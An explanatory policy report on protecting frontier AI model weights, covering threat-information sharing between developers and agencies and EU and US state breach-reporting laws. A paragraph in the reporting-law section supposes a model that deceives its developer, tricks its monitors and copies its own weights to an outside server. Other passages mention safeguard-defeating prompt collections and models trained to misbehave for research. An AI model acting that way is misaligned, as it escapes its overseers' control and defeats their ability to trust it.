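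*Closing the AI Security Gap* also argues that companies should protect some internal models more strictly than the ones they sell. For example, researchers keep versions without safeguards and train others to misbehave so they can study them. Some of these versions may never go through the tests that would trigger stronger security. The analysis recommends that companies keep a full inventory and automatically flag models that need closer examination.

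### Checking security without publishing the defences

Developers can't publish everything about their security, because many defences work less well once an attacker knows the details. Suppose a company's alarm sounds when more than 50 gigabytes leave a system in a day. A thief who knows the limit can take 40 gigabytes a day and copy a one-terabyte model in 25 days without setting it off. Anthropic plans to plant fake model weights, which honest staff have no reason to open, but this trap is useless against someone who knows which files are fake. A list of unrepaired flaws or the names of the people who approve access would help an attacker even more.

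Anthropic redacts its public roadmap for this reason and to protect its intellectual property, but shares the full version with all full-time employees, its board and its oversight trust. Many people can therefore read about gaps in the company's defences. In July Anthropic tightened access to another document, its periodic Risk Report. Only some employees (at least 200) now receive the full text, while other staff see a version with minimal redactions.

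In a redacted report in August, Anthropic admitted that a few contractors at data suppliers had obtained an access key and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This appears to be the incident that Bloomberg reported in April. The route stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped off the company, which then contained the access within 90 minutes. Publishing these facts gave attackers nothing useful, because Anthropic had already closed the route.

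A company can let outsiders see facts that it withholds from the public because they would still help a thief. Anthropic has such a procedure for its Risk Reports. Reviewers with no financial interest in the company receive a nearly complete copy and have 30 days to publish their opinion of the reasoning and of whether the redactions are justified. They may criticise Anthropic but not reveal confidential details. Anthropic has to hold a review only if the oversight trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the redactions prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions.

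A security audit would have to include an attack, because reviewers who read a report can still miss a badly configured server. The company could put a worthless file, as large as a real model, behind the same defences as its weights. The auditors would try to steal it with the budget and time that RAND gives to one class of attacker. They would publish the date, the class of attacker and whether they succeeded, but tell only the company how they attacked. Customers and governments could then compare developers' security without learning how to steal their models.

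A pass would apply only to that class of attacker and to the system as it was on that date. Auditors who depend on AI companies for their income might also hesitate to fail a company. The auditors' notes would be worth stealing, since they would describe how to breach several developers. Auditors could reduce that risk by leaving each company's notes on its own premises.

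## How firms and governments share threat information

A warning from one company might help the next company that the same attacker tries, whereas an audit only shows how well one developer guards its models. Anthropic says that other companies saw the same model copiers on their own services, so whichever company notices a campaign first has information its competitors need. However, sharing it takes work and carries legal risk, and the competitors get most of the benefit.

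### Why a company might keep quiet

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), by Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn of the University of Maryland, presents a mathematical model in which each firm chooses how much to spend on security and also benefits from what other firms tell it. In the model, sharing lets every firm reach the same level of protection for less money. But each firm does better still if it uses the others' information and withholds its own. Economists call this free-riding, and if every firm does it, no information is shared.

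Suppose five developers each discover one attack campaign a year. Warning the other four costs a developer $20,000 in engineers' and lawyers' time and saves each recipient $10,000. If all five send warnings, each spends $20,000, receives warnings worth $40,000 and ends up $20,000 ahead. A developer that receives the other four warnings but sends none keeps the full $40,000. If the other four stay silent, a developer that shares loses $20,000. Each developer therefore saves $20,000 by staying silent, whatever the others do, but if all five stay silent, none of them gains anything.

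The five can change this by expelling any member that never contributes. A silent member would then gain an extra $20,000 once and lose $20,000 in every later year. But this works only if the others can tell that the member is withholding warnings, and a company that sends none may have found nothing.

Gordon and his colleagues also showed that sharing doesn't always make firms safer. Each firm spends less on its own security because it can rely partly on the others' discoveries, and the cuts can outweigh what the firms learn. A developer that receives good warnings might, for example, shrink the team that would have found the next attack campaign.

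Legal risks also discourage companies from sharing threat information. Before 2015, an American company that reported a weakness in its systems risked revealing business secrets to competitors, attracting an antitrust investigation and provoking shareholder lawsuits, according to CNAS's *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026). In May 2000, a financial industry group learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the US government did, but didn't directly alert the responsible agencies. The virus eventually reached an estimated 10 per cent of all devices connected to the internet. A few hours' notice matters when a virus spreads by email, though nobody knows how much damage a direct warning would have prevented.

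Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, is a particular worry for AI developers because the few companies that would exchange warnings compete for the same customers. If they agreed to ban a customer, a court might treat the agreement as a boycott. The risk is smaller if one company shares facts and each of the others decides for itself how to respond.

### What the 2015 Act protects

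Congress tried to reduce these risks with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as CISA, the cybersecurity agency. Sharing under the Act is voluntary. The Act protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, over threat indicators they share with the federal government or other companies, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

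The government can't release shared threat information under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and regulators can't use it against the company that shared it. Sharing also doesn't cost the company its attorney-client privilege, the right to keep legal advice confidential, according to the lawyers' summary in Mondaq's *Expiration of critical cyber information sharing law creates confusion about authorities*. The information-sharing law also protects some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretap rules.

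These protections cover only the act of sharing information, so customers can still sue a company for losing their data. CNAS writes that the protection is stronger for information sent through channels that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has designated, while the lawyers' summary also mentions law enforcement. A company would be wise to ask its lawyers before calling an FBI agent directly.

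The Act covers break-ins more clearly than it covers copying through paid accounts. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates a consumer's terms of service. Someone who opens an account under a real name and trains a model on the answers may have done nothing more than violate those terms. A lawyer could argue that the Act covers most of the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI described, because fake identities and attempts to get round technical controls go beyond a terms-of-service violation, and because a business contract is not a consumer agreement. But a company deciding whether to send a warning wants more legal certainty than that argument provides.

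Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information. He told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but that he would "absolutely" add distillation attacks. An article he co-wrote for CNAS proposes additions such as unusual patterns of questions and coordinated attempts to extract a model's abilities. It also notes that DHS updated its guidance on the Act in November 2025 without mentioning AI.

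Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, and since that ended the law has depended on short extensions, mostly attached to government funding bills.

| Period | Status of the 2015 Act |
| --- | --- |
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| October to mid-November 2025 | Lapsed for more than six weeks |
| Mid-November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Temporarily restored |
| 31 January to 2 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
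| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | Temporarily restored |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | Extended by the funding bill that DiMolfetta (2026) covered in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* |

Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, is the obstacle to a longer renewal. He can block the bill, and he wants an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, which is a separate issue from sharing threat information. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has proposed two ten-year extensions, one of which would have applied the protections retroactively to the 2025 lapse.

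The House version of the annual defence bill would also renew the Act until 2035 and add a definition of AI, and in a letter dated 1 November, 35 business associations urged Congress to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate had not begun debating its own version by then.

It is hard to say how much damage the uncertainty has done. A congressional staff member quoted by CNAS estimated that the Act's expiry could cut the flow of threat information by 80 to 90 per cent. In October 2026, Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, though the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. This doesn't quite contradict the estimate, because the Act was in force when he spoke. His members also have existing agreements with one another,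 so they had less reason to stop than a company sharing for the first time, which is closer to the position of many AI developers.

### Developers telling one another

The main private channel runs through the Frontier Model Forum. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in March 2025 they all signed a voluntary agreement to share information. It covers three categories, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

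- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as a prompt that gets round its safeguards.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members may share the names of suspected attackers, their methods and threat indicators.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.

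Most of the leaks and thefts in earlier sections would fall into the threats category, if they qualified at all. The agreement is meant to manage risks to national security and public safety, so a member couldn't use it to report every stolen document. This narrow scope is useful because engineers are more likely to read warnings if they receive only relevant ones.

Members may use what they receive only for listed purposes, such as detecting attacks, testing models and improving safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), information sharing quickly loses value if participants fear that it will lead to regulatory penalties or lawsuits, or help their competitors. The limits on use address the fear of helping competitors, but they depend heavily on trust because a company that sends a warning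 can't see what a competitor's engineers do with it.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of prompts that defeat safeguards. It said this material had helped members improve their systems and produce guidance on requests with both harmless and dangerous uses. The Forum didn't name an attack that a warning had stopped or say how many warnings members had shared.

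Adversarial distillation gave the members a more immediate reason to cooperate. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. In April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information about distillation through the Forum, but that uncertainty about antitrust law limited what they shared. Their caution is understandable, since copying a model is partly a commercial problem, and companies that jointly shut out a foreign competitor could be protecting the public, their profits or both.

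The Forum's information sharing also covers only its members. xAI, another reported target of copying, was not on the member list that the Forum published in May 2026. Someone banned for copying by all six members could therefore move to another provider that doesn't know about the bans. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI developers first, and to build more channels to governments.

### Between developers and US agencies

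In January 2025, CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* for companies that want to share information with the government through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a CISA programme that brings together agencies, companies and foreign partners. The playbook has a checklist of what to send, including a description of the incident, how the company detected it, and which AI systems and users it affected. Smith (2025), in *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community*, reports that companies can send this information by email.

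The guide also describes what CISA may do with the information. A company may hesitate to report a weakness if it doesn't know who will read about it. Using the guide is voluntary and creates no regulatory duty.

About 150 specialists helped shape the guide through two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary attack. Microsoft hosted the first in Virginia, and Scale AI, a supplier of training data, hosted the second in California. At the second, AI companies and operators of essential services tested a draft, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. An exercise can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but it is a weaker test of whether a company will call in a real attack, because the participants aren't risking a lawsuit or bad publicity.

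Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration* reports that the guide excludes AI safety concerns involving risks to life, health, property or the environment. It would cover a stolen access key, but not a discovery that a model can help design a weapon. A developer who made such a discovery would be more likely to turn to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers.

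The FBI can investigate who is behind an attack and obtain warrants, as it did in the Google and OpenAI cases. The NSA collects foreign intelligence and has its own AI Security Center, so it may recognise an attacker that no company could identify. But it may be unable to explain how it knows, because information from a spy or an intercepted message is usually classified. A warning that omits the source can be too vague for a security team to use.

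### A British alternative

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, runs a free service called Early Warning that partly avoids the free-rider problem. Organisations that join register their internet addresses and domain names. The NCSC compares these with reports of malicious activity from government, commercial and other sources, and tells the organisation concerned about any match.

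Britain's warning service doesn't depend on competitors volunteering warnings, because the state pays for much of the work. The service could alert a developer to an infected machine on its own network, but it wouldn't detect fraudulent customers, because their addresses don't belong to the developer. Britain has also relied on voluntary exchange for warnings that only another company can give. In 2013 the government launched a partnership through which companies and officials could discuss attacks confidentially online.

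### Following one cluster of accounts

An invented case shows how these channels would work together. Company A, an AI developer, finds 400 accounts that send variations of the same prompt day and night. The accounts share 12 payment cards and 60 internet addresses. Company A suspects adversarial distillation and bans the accounts, then considers whether to warn Company B.

Company A can't send everything it has. Under the 2015 Act, a company must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. Company A also has to protect its customers' privacy and its own secrets.

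| What Company A has | What it might send | Reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names and email addresses | The pattern in the email addresses, such as two words and four digits | The operators may have stolen a real person's identity |
| Card numbers | A coded fingerprint of each number | Company B needs to find matches, not charge the cards |
| Internet addresses | The addresses, with dates and times | Someone else may use an address next week |
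| Full conversations | The repeated part of the prompt | The conversations may include other people's private information |
| Details of its detection system | A general description | A leak would help the copyist avoid detection |
| Prices and sales figures | Nothing | Sharing them with a competitor could break antitrust law |

A hash function always turns the same card number into the same fingerprint, a string of characters, so Company B could look for matches without seeing the original number. But a 16-digit card number is easy to guess. If an outsider knows the six digits that identify the bank, only nine digits are left to guess, because a standard rule determines the last digit from the others. A good graphics card can try all one billion possibilities in about a second. The companies therefore have to mix a secret key into the calculation and keep that key from anyone else who receives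 the fingerprints.

Company A also marks the warning with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a common set of rules about who may see a message. A red label restricts the warning to its direct recipients. An amber label allows them to share it with colleagues and clients who need it, and a green label allows them to share it with the wider security community. A clear label allows anyone to see it. If Company A chooses red, Company B's analyst might not be allowed to give the addresses to the engineer who runs the filter. If it chooses green, the warning would reach more defenders, but the copyist would also be more likely to hear about it.

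The warning can stall before it leaves Company A, because Company A's lawyers have to decide whether the 2015 Act and the Forum's agreement each cover suspected distillation. If that takes a week and the reseller behind the accounts replaces them every three days, most of the internet addresses may be out of date by the time Company B receives them. The prompt is likely to stay useful for longer, because the copyist has built its data collection around that prompt.

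Company B then searches its own traffic. Two matching cards and the same prompt would be strong evidence, while a single matching address could belong to honest customers on a shared network. If Company B finds 150 related accounts and reports back five cards that Company A hadn't seen, both companies benefit, which makes the next warning easier to justify.

Company A can send a similar warning to CISA through the JCDC. Analysts there might connect it with reports from other companies and alert providers that don't belong to the Forum. An FBI investigator might trace the payments, or the NSA might know who rents the addresses. The agencies could use this information in a public advisory, as they did in September 2026. But they also have to protect investigations and intelligence sources, so the advisory might again lack the details that Company B needs for its filter.

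Governments may also be slow to send information back to companies because agencies lack staff. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had been sending fewer alerts, which he attributed to lower "staffing and dollars" for federal cybersecurity. Companies that hear nothing back after sending a warning have less reason to send another.

### Two organisations called AI-ISAC

An ISAC, or information sharing and analysis centre, could speed up some of this sharing by collecting warnings from one industry and distributing them to its members. Banks, hospitals and water companies already have such centres. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told DHS to set one up for AI, working with CAISI and the White House's cyber office.

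Progress has been slow. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that a draft memo was still going through the agencies and that there was no timeline. The AI information-sharing center would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Officials were still considering how to divide its leadership between government and industry, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The government does not appear to have announced the center's opening since then.

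Andersen wanted to get the design right so that industry wouldn't feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group". A private organisation had already taken the name AI-ISAC more than three months earlier. Its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced a body based at the offices of an association of information-sharing organisations in Florida. It calls itself a "globally trusted platform", which is a large claim for a new organisation. It is separate from the centre that the Action Plan ordered, so a developer that joins it has not joined a government programme.

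IT-ISAC, the existing centre for information technology companies, doubts that anyone needs a new one for AI. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate centre for phishing. IT-ISAC already has forums for AI threats, and a council connects it with the centres for other sectors. The government can already share any useful intelligence it has through these channels.

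IT-ISAC has an interest in whether a new centre is created, since it would compete with IT-ISAC for members and attention. Its argument against a new centre is still convincing when criminals use AI to attack a bank, because the banking sector's own centre understands what banks have to protect, but less so when the target is an AI developer. Few members of a general technology centre have model weights that a state might steal, or see thousands of fake customers trying to copy a product's reasoning. A small group for AI developers within IT-ISAC might meet their needs without a new organisation, if the developers joined.

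While the AI-ISAC waited, the government opened a different channel within weeks. President Trump ordered a clearinghouse for software flaws in June 2026, and the White House announced it in July under the name Gold Eagle (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). AI models can now find so many flaws that companies risk checking the same ones twice. Gold Eagle's staff confirm reports, remove duplicates and help to arrange repairs. They could handle a problem like the flaw in the image component that let Hacktron's researchers into OpenAI's forum, but not Company A's cluster of fraudulent accounts, because there is no faulty software to repair.

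Companies considering Gold Eagle have familiar questions about liability and confidentiality, according to the lawyers' guide in Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

### The missing protection in ANCHOR-CI

Companies and agencies also need a place to discuss problems that are too complex for email. From 2006, representatives of essential industries met officials through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The US Department of Homeland Security abolished it in March 2025. Representatives of some industries told Cybersecurity Dive that their industries then stopped discussing sensitive matters with the government.

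On 1 July 2026, DHS published its plan for a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). CISA manages it and approves the members of its councils. Each council can represent a sector, an industry that spans several sectors, a region, or a problem that affects several sectors. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official suggests AI threats as a subject for the last kind of council. Such a council could give AI developers a place, which they lacked under the old system because AI is not one of the 16 official infrastructure sectors.

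Industry's main complaint is that ANCHOR-CI lacks the liability protections CIPAC offered. Smart Cities Dive quotes Errol Weiss, security chief at the health sector's ISAC, as saying that industry leaders had relied on CIPAC's legal protections to talk candidly. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) raises the same concern for water companies.

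CIPAC may never have given participants general protection from lawsuits. CISA's guide to the council (2024) describes an exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires such meetings to be open to the public, but doesn't mention immunity from lawsuits or antitrust claims. CISA also warns that the council's records remain subject to the Freedom of Information Act, although exemptions for trade secrets and some other material may apply. ANCHOR-CI is also exempt from the open-meeting requirement, according to the official notice quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*.

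The loss may therefore be smaller than the complaints suggest. A government compliance officer attended every CIPAC meeting and an official approved the agenda, which may have reassured companies that nobody would accuse them of collusion. Companies also had the 2015 Act, which covers threat indicators, including those shared in meetings. But executives who believe they have lost protection will probably talk less, whatever the old rules provided.

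The Act also doesn't cover everything said in a long discussion. If Company A gives a council its list of suspicious addresses, that is probably a threat indicator. But if the company's security chief then admits that it has postponed repairs to save money, a shareholder's lawyer could try to use the admission against the company. Companies would be even more exposed if the Act lapsed while ANCHOR-CI had no protections of its own.

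On 12 November, members of the president's AI task force discussed how operators of essential services could report weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. They also discussed national standards for reports from AI developers. Neither discussion has yet led to a legal protection.

### Has sharing stopped an attack?

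There is good evidence that companies have signed agreements, held exercises and sent one another information, but much less evidence that this has stopped an attack on an AI developer. The Frontier Model Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements" after its first year but didn't describe any in enough detail for an outsider to check. CNAS claims that the 2015 Act demonstrably improved American cyber defences, but relies largely on a letter from industry groups that benefit from the law.

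Better evidence comes from outside AI. In December 2020, the security firm FireEye discovered that intruders had entered its network through a tampered update from SolarWinds, a software supplier. FireEye published threat indicators, which other victims used to search their own systems. It then worked with Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy to take over a web address that the malicious software contacted, and used it to send a signal that switched the software off. This disabled part of an active attack, but it didn't remove intruders who had already installed other ways in.

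Outside warnings have also worked in some AI incidents, leading Anthropic to cut off the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview and DeepSeek to close its open database. These warnings required only that someone notice a problem and know whom to tell, and neither is known to have come through the Forum, CISA or an ISAC.

These cases were easier than Company A's. An outsider who finds an open database has no customers to protect and may gain publicity by reporting it, while Company A would be helping a competitor at some risk to itself. The formal channels exist for warnings like Company A's, and they could be working better than the public record suggests. A company that bans a copyist after a private tip has little reason to announce it, and the Forum's members have promised to keep what they share confidential.

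The Forum could settle part of this without revealing anyone's secrets by publishing how many warnings led another member to find related activity, and how many days passed between the first discovery and the second company's response. If most warnings arrived after the accounts were gone, members would know to shift time from improving the content of warnings to shortening the legal review.

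## Legal duties to secure models and report breaches

Members of the Frontier Model Forum choose which attacks to tell one another about, but the European Union and three US states require the largest AI developers to protect their models and report certain incidents to an authority. The 2015 information-sharing law protects American companies that volunteer information but imposes no such duties.

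### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model poses this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't define "adequate". Its preamble mentions securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, but a preamble only helps courts interpret the rules. Releasing a model under an open licence doesn't automatically exempt the developer, according to the news site Arab48 (2026).

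In July 2025, the EU published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that adds some detail to the Act's requirements. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the code or in another way. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, each signatory names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, which roughly matches RAND's OC3. The signatory encrypts unreleased weights, restricts access to them, commissions independent security reviews and keeps a register of every device that holds the weights. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one.

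California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A common estimate of the calculations needed for training is

6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Meta trained the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That comes to about 5.5 × 10²³ calculations, less than a hundredth of California's threshold and about an eighteenth of the EU's. A repeat of the 2023 LLaMA leak would therefore probably fall outside these laws.

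According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework describing, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering. SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so the company in effect writes its own standard, and the state can penalise it for failing to meet that standard.

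New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 copy most of this. The governor signed New York's final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, reports that Illinois followed on 6 July.

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to have an annual independent audit. Auditors check whether the developer has followed its framework, which they can read unredacted. The developer may require them to work on its premises and forbid them to copy anything. The auditors don't have to test the defences by attacking them.

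| | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Start** | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | July 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| **Who is covered** | Providers of models with systemic risk | Signatories with such models | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | As in California |
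| **Assets named** | The model and its physical infrastructure | Mainly unreleased weights | Weights | Weights | Weights |
| **What triggers a report of theft** | Serious harm to people, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | Theft that results in death or bodily injury | As in California | As in California |
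| **Deadline** | Without undue delay | 5 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| **Recipient** | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| **Confidentiality** | Officials must protect trade secrets | As under the Act | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt | Exempt |
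| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In each of the three states, every developer above the computing threshold has to report incidents, but the fine for not reporting applies only to those with revenue above $500 million. A start-up with less revenue that trained a very large model and hid an incident would break the law without risking that fine.

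The EU's penalties are much larger than California's. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million per violation in California.

### A theft of weights before anyone is hurt

Suppose that in February 2027 a large American developer discovers that an intruder has copied all the weights of its best closed model. All five sets of rules apply to the company, which has signed the Code. Nobody knows who the intruder is, and as far as anyone can tell, nobody has used the copy.

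The three states count unauthorised access to model weights, or exfiltration of them, as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Otherwise, none of them requires a report. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger doesn't change this, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. For stolen weights, the Illinois law is narrower than the Daily Herald's description, which said developers will have to report incidents that "could cause harm".

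The EU Act probably doesn't require a report either, since nobody has suffered any of the harms it lists. Losing exclusive control of such a valuable file is arguably serious harm to property, but a company that wanted to stay silent could argue that it isn't.

The Code is the only one of the five that clearly calls for a report, due within five days, and it is voluntary. A signatory that didn't report wouldn't automatically break the law, but it would lose its simplest way of showing that it complies with the Act.

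Suppose someone uses the stolen model eight months later to plan an attack that injures people. The developer would have to tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but these deadlines start only when it learns enough about what happened. The developer can't see how anyone uses a stolen copy, so it may never connect the attack with its own weights, and the deadlines may never start.

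New York's legislature originally chose a wider rule. The version that the governor first signed included theft, inadvertent release and unauthorised access to weights among its safety incidents, according to the National Law Review. To count, the event also had to suggest that the model could cause critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Theft of a leading model's weights could well have met that condition before anyone was hurt. The amendment, printed in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced this list with California's definition.

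New York could still restore some of what it removed. The amended Act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. A developer might challenge a rule requiring it to report what the legislature had just deleted, so the requirement would be easier to defend if the legislature changed the definition itself.

The state laws treat a model that escapes differently from one that a person steals. A developer has to report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, even if nobody is hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer would probably have to report a model that tricked its monitors and copied its own weights to an outside server, but would not have to report a spy copying the same file to the same server.

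SB 53's section on whistleblowers has a wider definition, which includes a theft of weights that causes damage to or loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees the section protects, but not what the company must report. An employee responsible for managing these risks could still tell the Attorney General about a theft if they reasonably believed that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public.

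### A leaked algorithmic insight

Suppose instead that a researcher describes an unpublished training technique to a friend at a rival company. The technique halves the cost of training, and the rival starts using it within weeks.

No law in the table requires the developer to report this leak. The three state laws mention only weights. The EU Act's preamble lists algorithms among the things worth securing, so the leak might be evidence that the developer's protection was inadequate, but the duty to report still depends on serious harm. Under the Code, theft of the technique from a code repository might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, but it would be hard to describe a conversation between friends that way.

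A developer whose technique leaks can sue or go to the FBI under trade-secret law, but it doesn't have to do either. This is somewhat reasonable, because a leaked technique may hurt only the company that owned it, and officials would learn little from a report of every indiscreet conversation. Leaving the choice to the developer is harder to defend when the technique would make dangerous models much cheaper to build.

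The loss of development artefacts, such as a stolen access key, a copied code repository or a list of a model's untested weaknesses, also wouldn't by itself require a report to any of the three states. Adversarial distillation wouldn't require one either, because the copier never accesses the weights. Ordinary data-breach laws may apply if the thief also takes personal information, so a company could have to disclose the loss of its customers' addresses but not the loss of its training recipe.

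Another gap in these laws is that they don't cover suppliers. They place duties on the company that develops the model, so a supplier like Mercor, which holds instructions and training examples from several competing developers, has no duty under these laws to report a theft.

### Enforcement so far

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but that can't be right, because the press had reported them three days earlier.

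In the Euractiv report *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the main aim of the Commission's request was to learn how developers reduce risks to keep humans or AI from stealing the model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after its release.

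It is less clear how many companies had to answer questions about security. On 1 September a Commission spokesman said there were more than thirty recipients in total, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Euractiv links that number to a separate set of requests about copyright. Virkkunen confirmed only that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, and that the Commission had left out others because it was already in close contact with them.

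A request for information doesn't mean a company has done anything wrong. Euractiv reports that a company that ignores a request receives a second one before it risks a fine, and that the Commission can go on to test a model itself or demand specific changes. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission can't yet hold every model to the same rules.

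Less information is available from the United States. New York's and Illinois' laws hadn't taken effect by early December 2026. California's had been in force for eleven months, but its first annual summary of incidents isn't due until 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That summary will be anonymous and combine all the cases. If it lists no thefts of weights, readers won't be able to tell whether there were none or whether thefts took place but injured nobody.

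### The White House accord and the withdrawn export rule

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force, so no official can fine a signatory for ignoring it.

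The accord may still have some effect, because an external auditor could ask how a company guards its weights, and a company that had publicly promised an audit would be embarrassed to refuse. But if the auditor discovered an unreported theft, the accord would give the government no power to punish the company for hiding it.

The federal government had briefly tried a binding rule on weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued an export rule covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for many transfers by firms based in the United States and 18 close allies. The rule did not restrict open-weight models, but it set security standards for storing closed weights in other countries.

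In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and wouldn't enforce it. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend countries outside the favoured group. The rule's licensing requirement would have done little directly against theft, because spies don't apply for export licences. Its storage standards might have helped more, because they would have set a minimum level of protection instead of letting each company set its own.

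### Should reporting be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory reporting is that the company decides whether to disclose a theft, while other people bear much of the harm. Disclosure can upset investors and attract lawsuits, whereas staying silent does the company little harm but leaves other developers and the government unprepared. OpenAI's executives didn't tell the FBI about the 2023 intrusion, partly because they had concluded on their own that the intruder wasn't working for a state.

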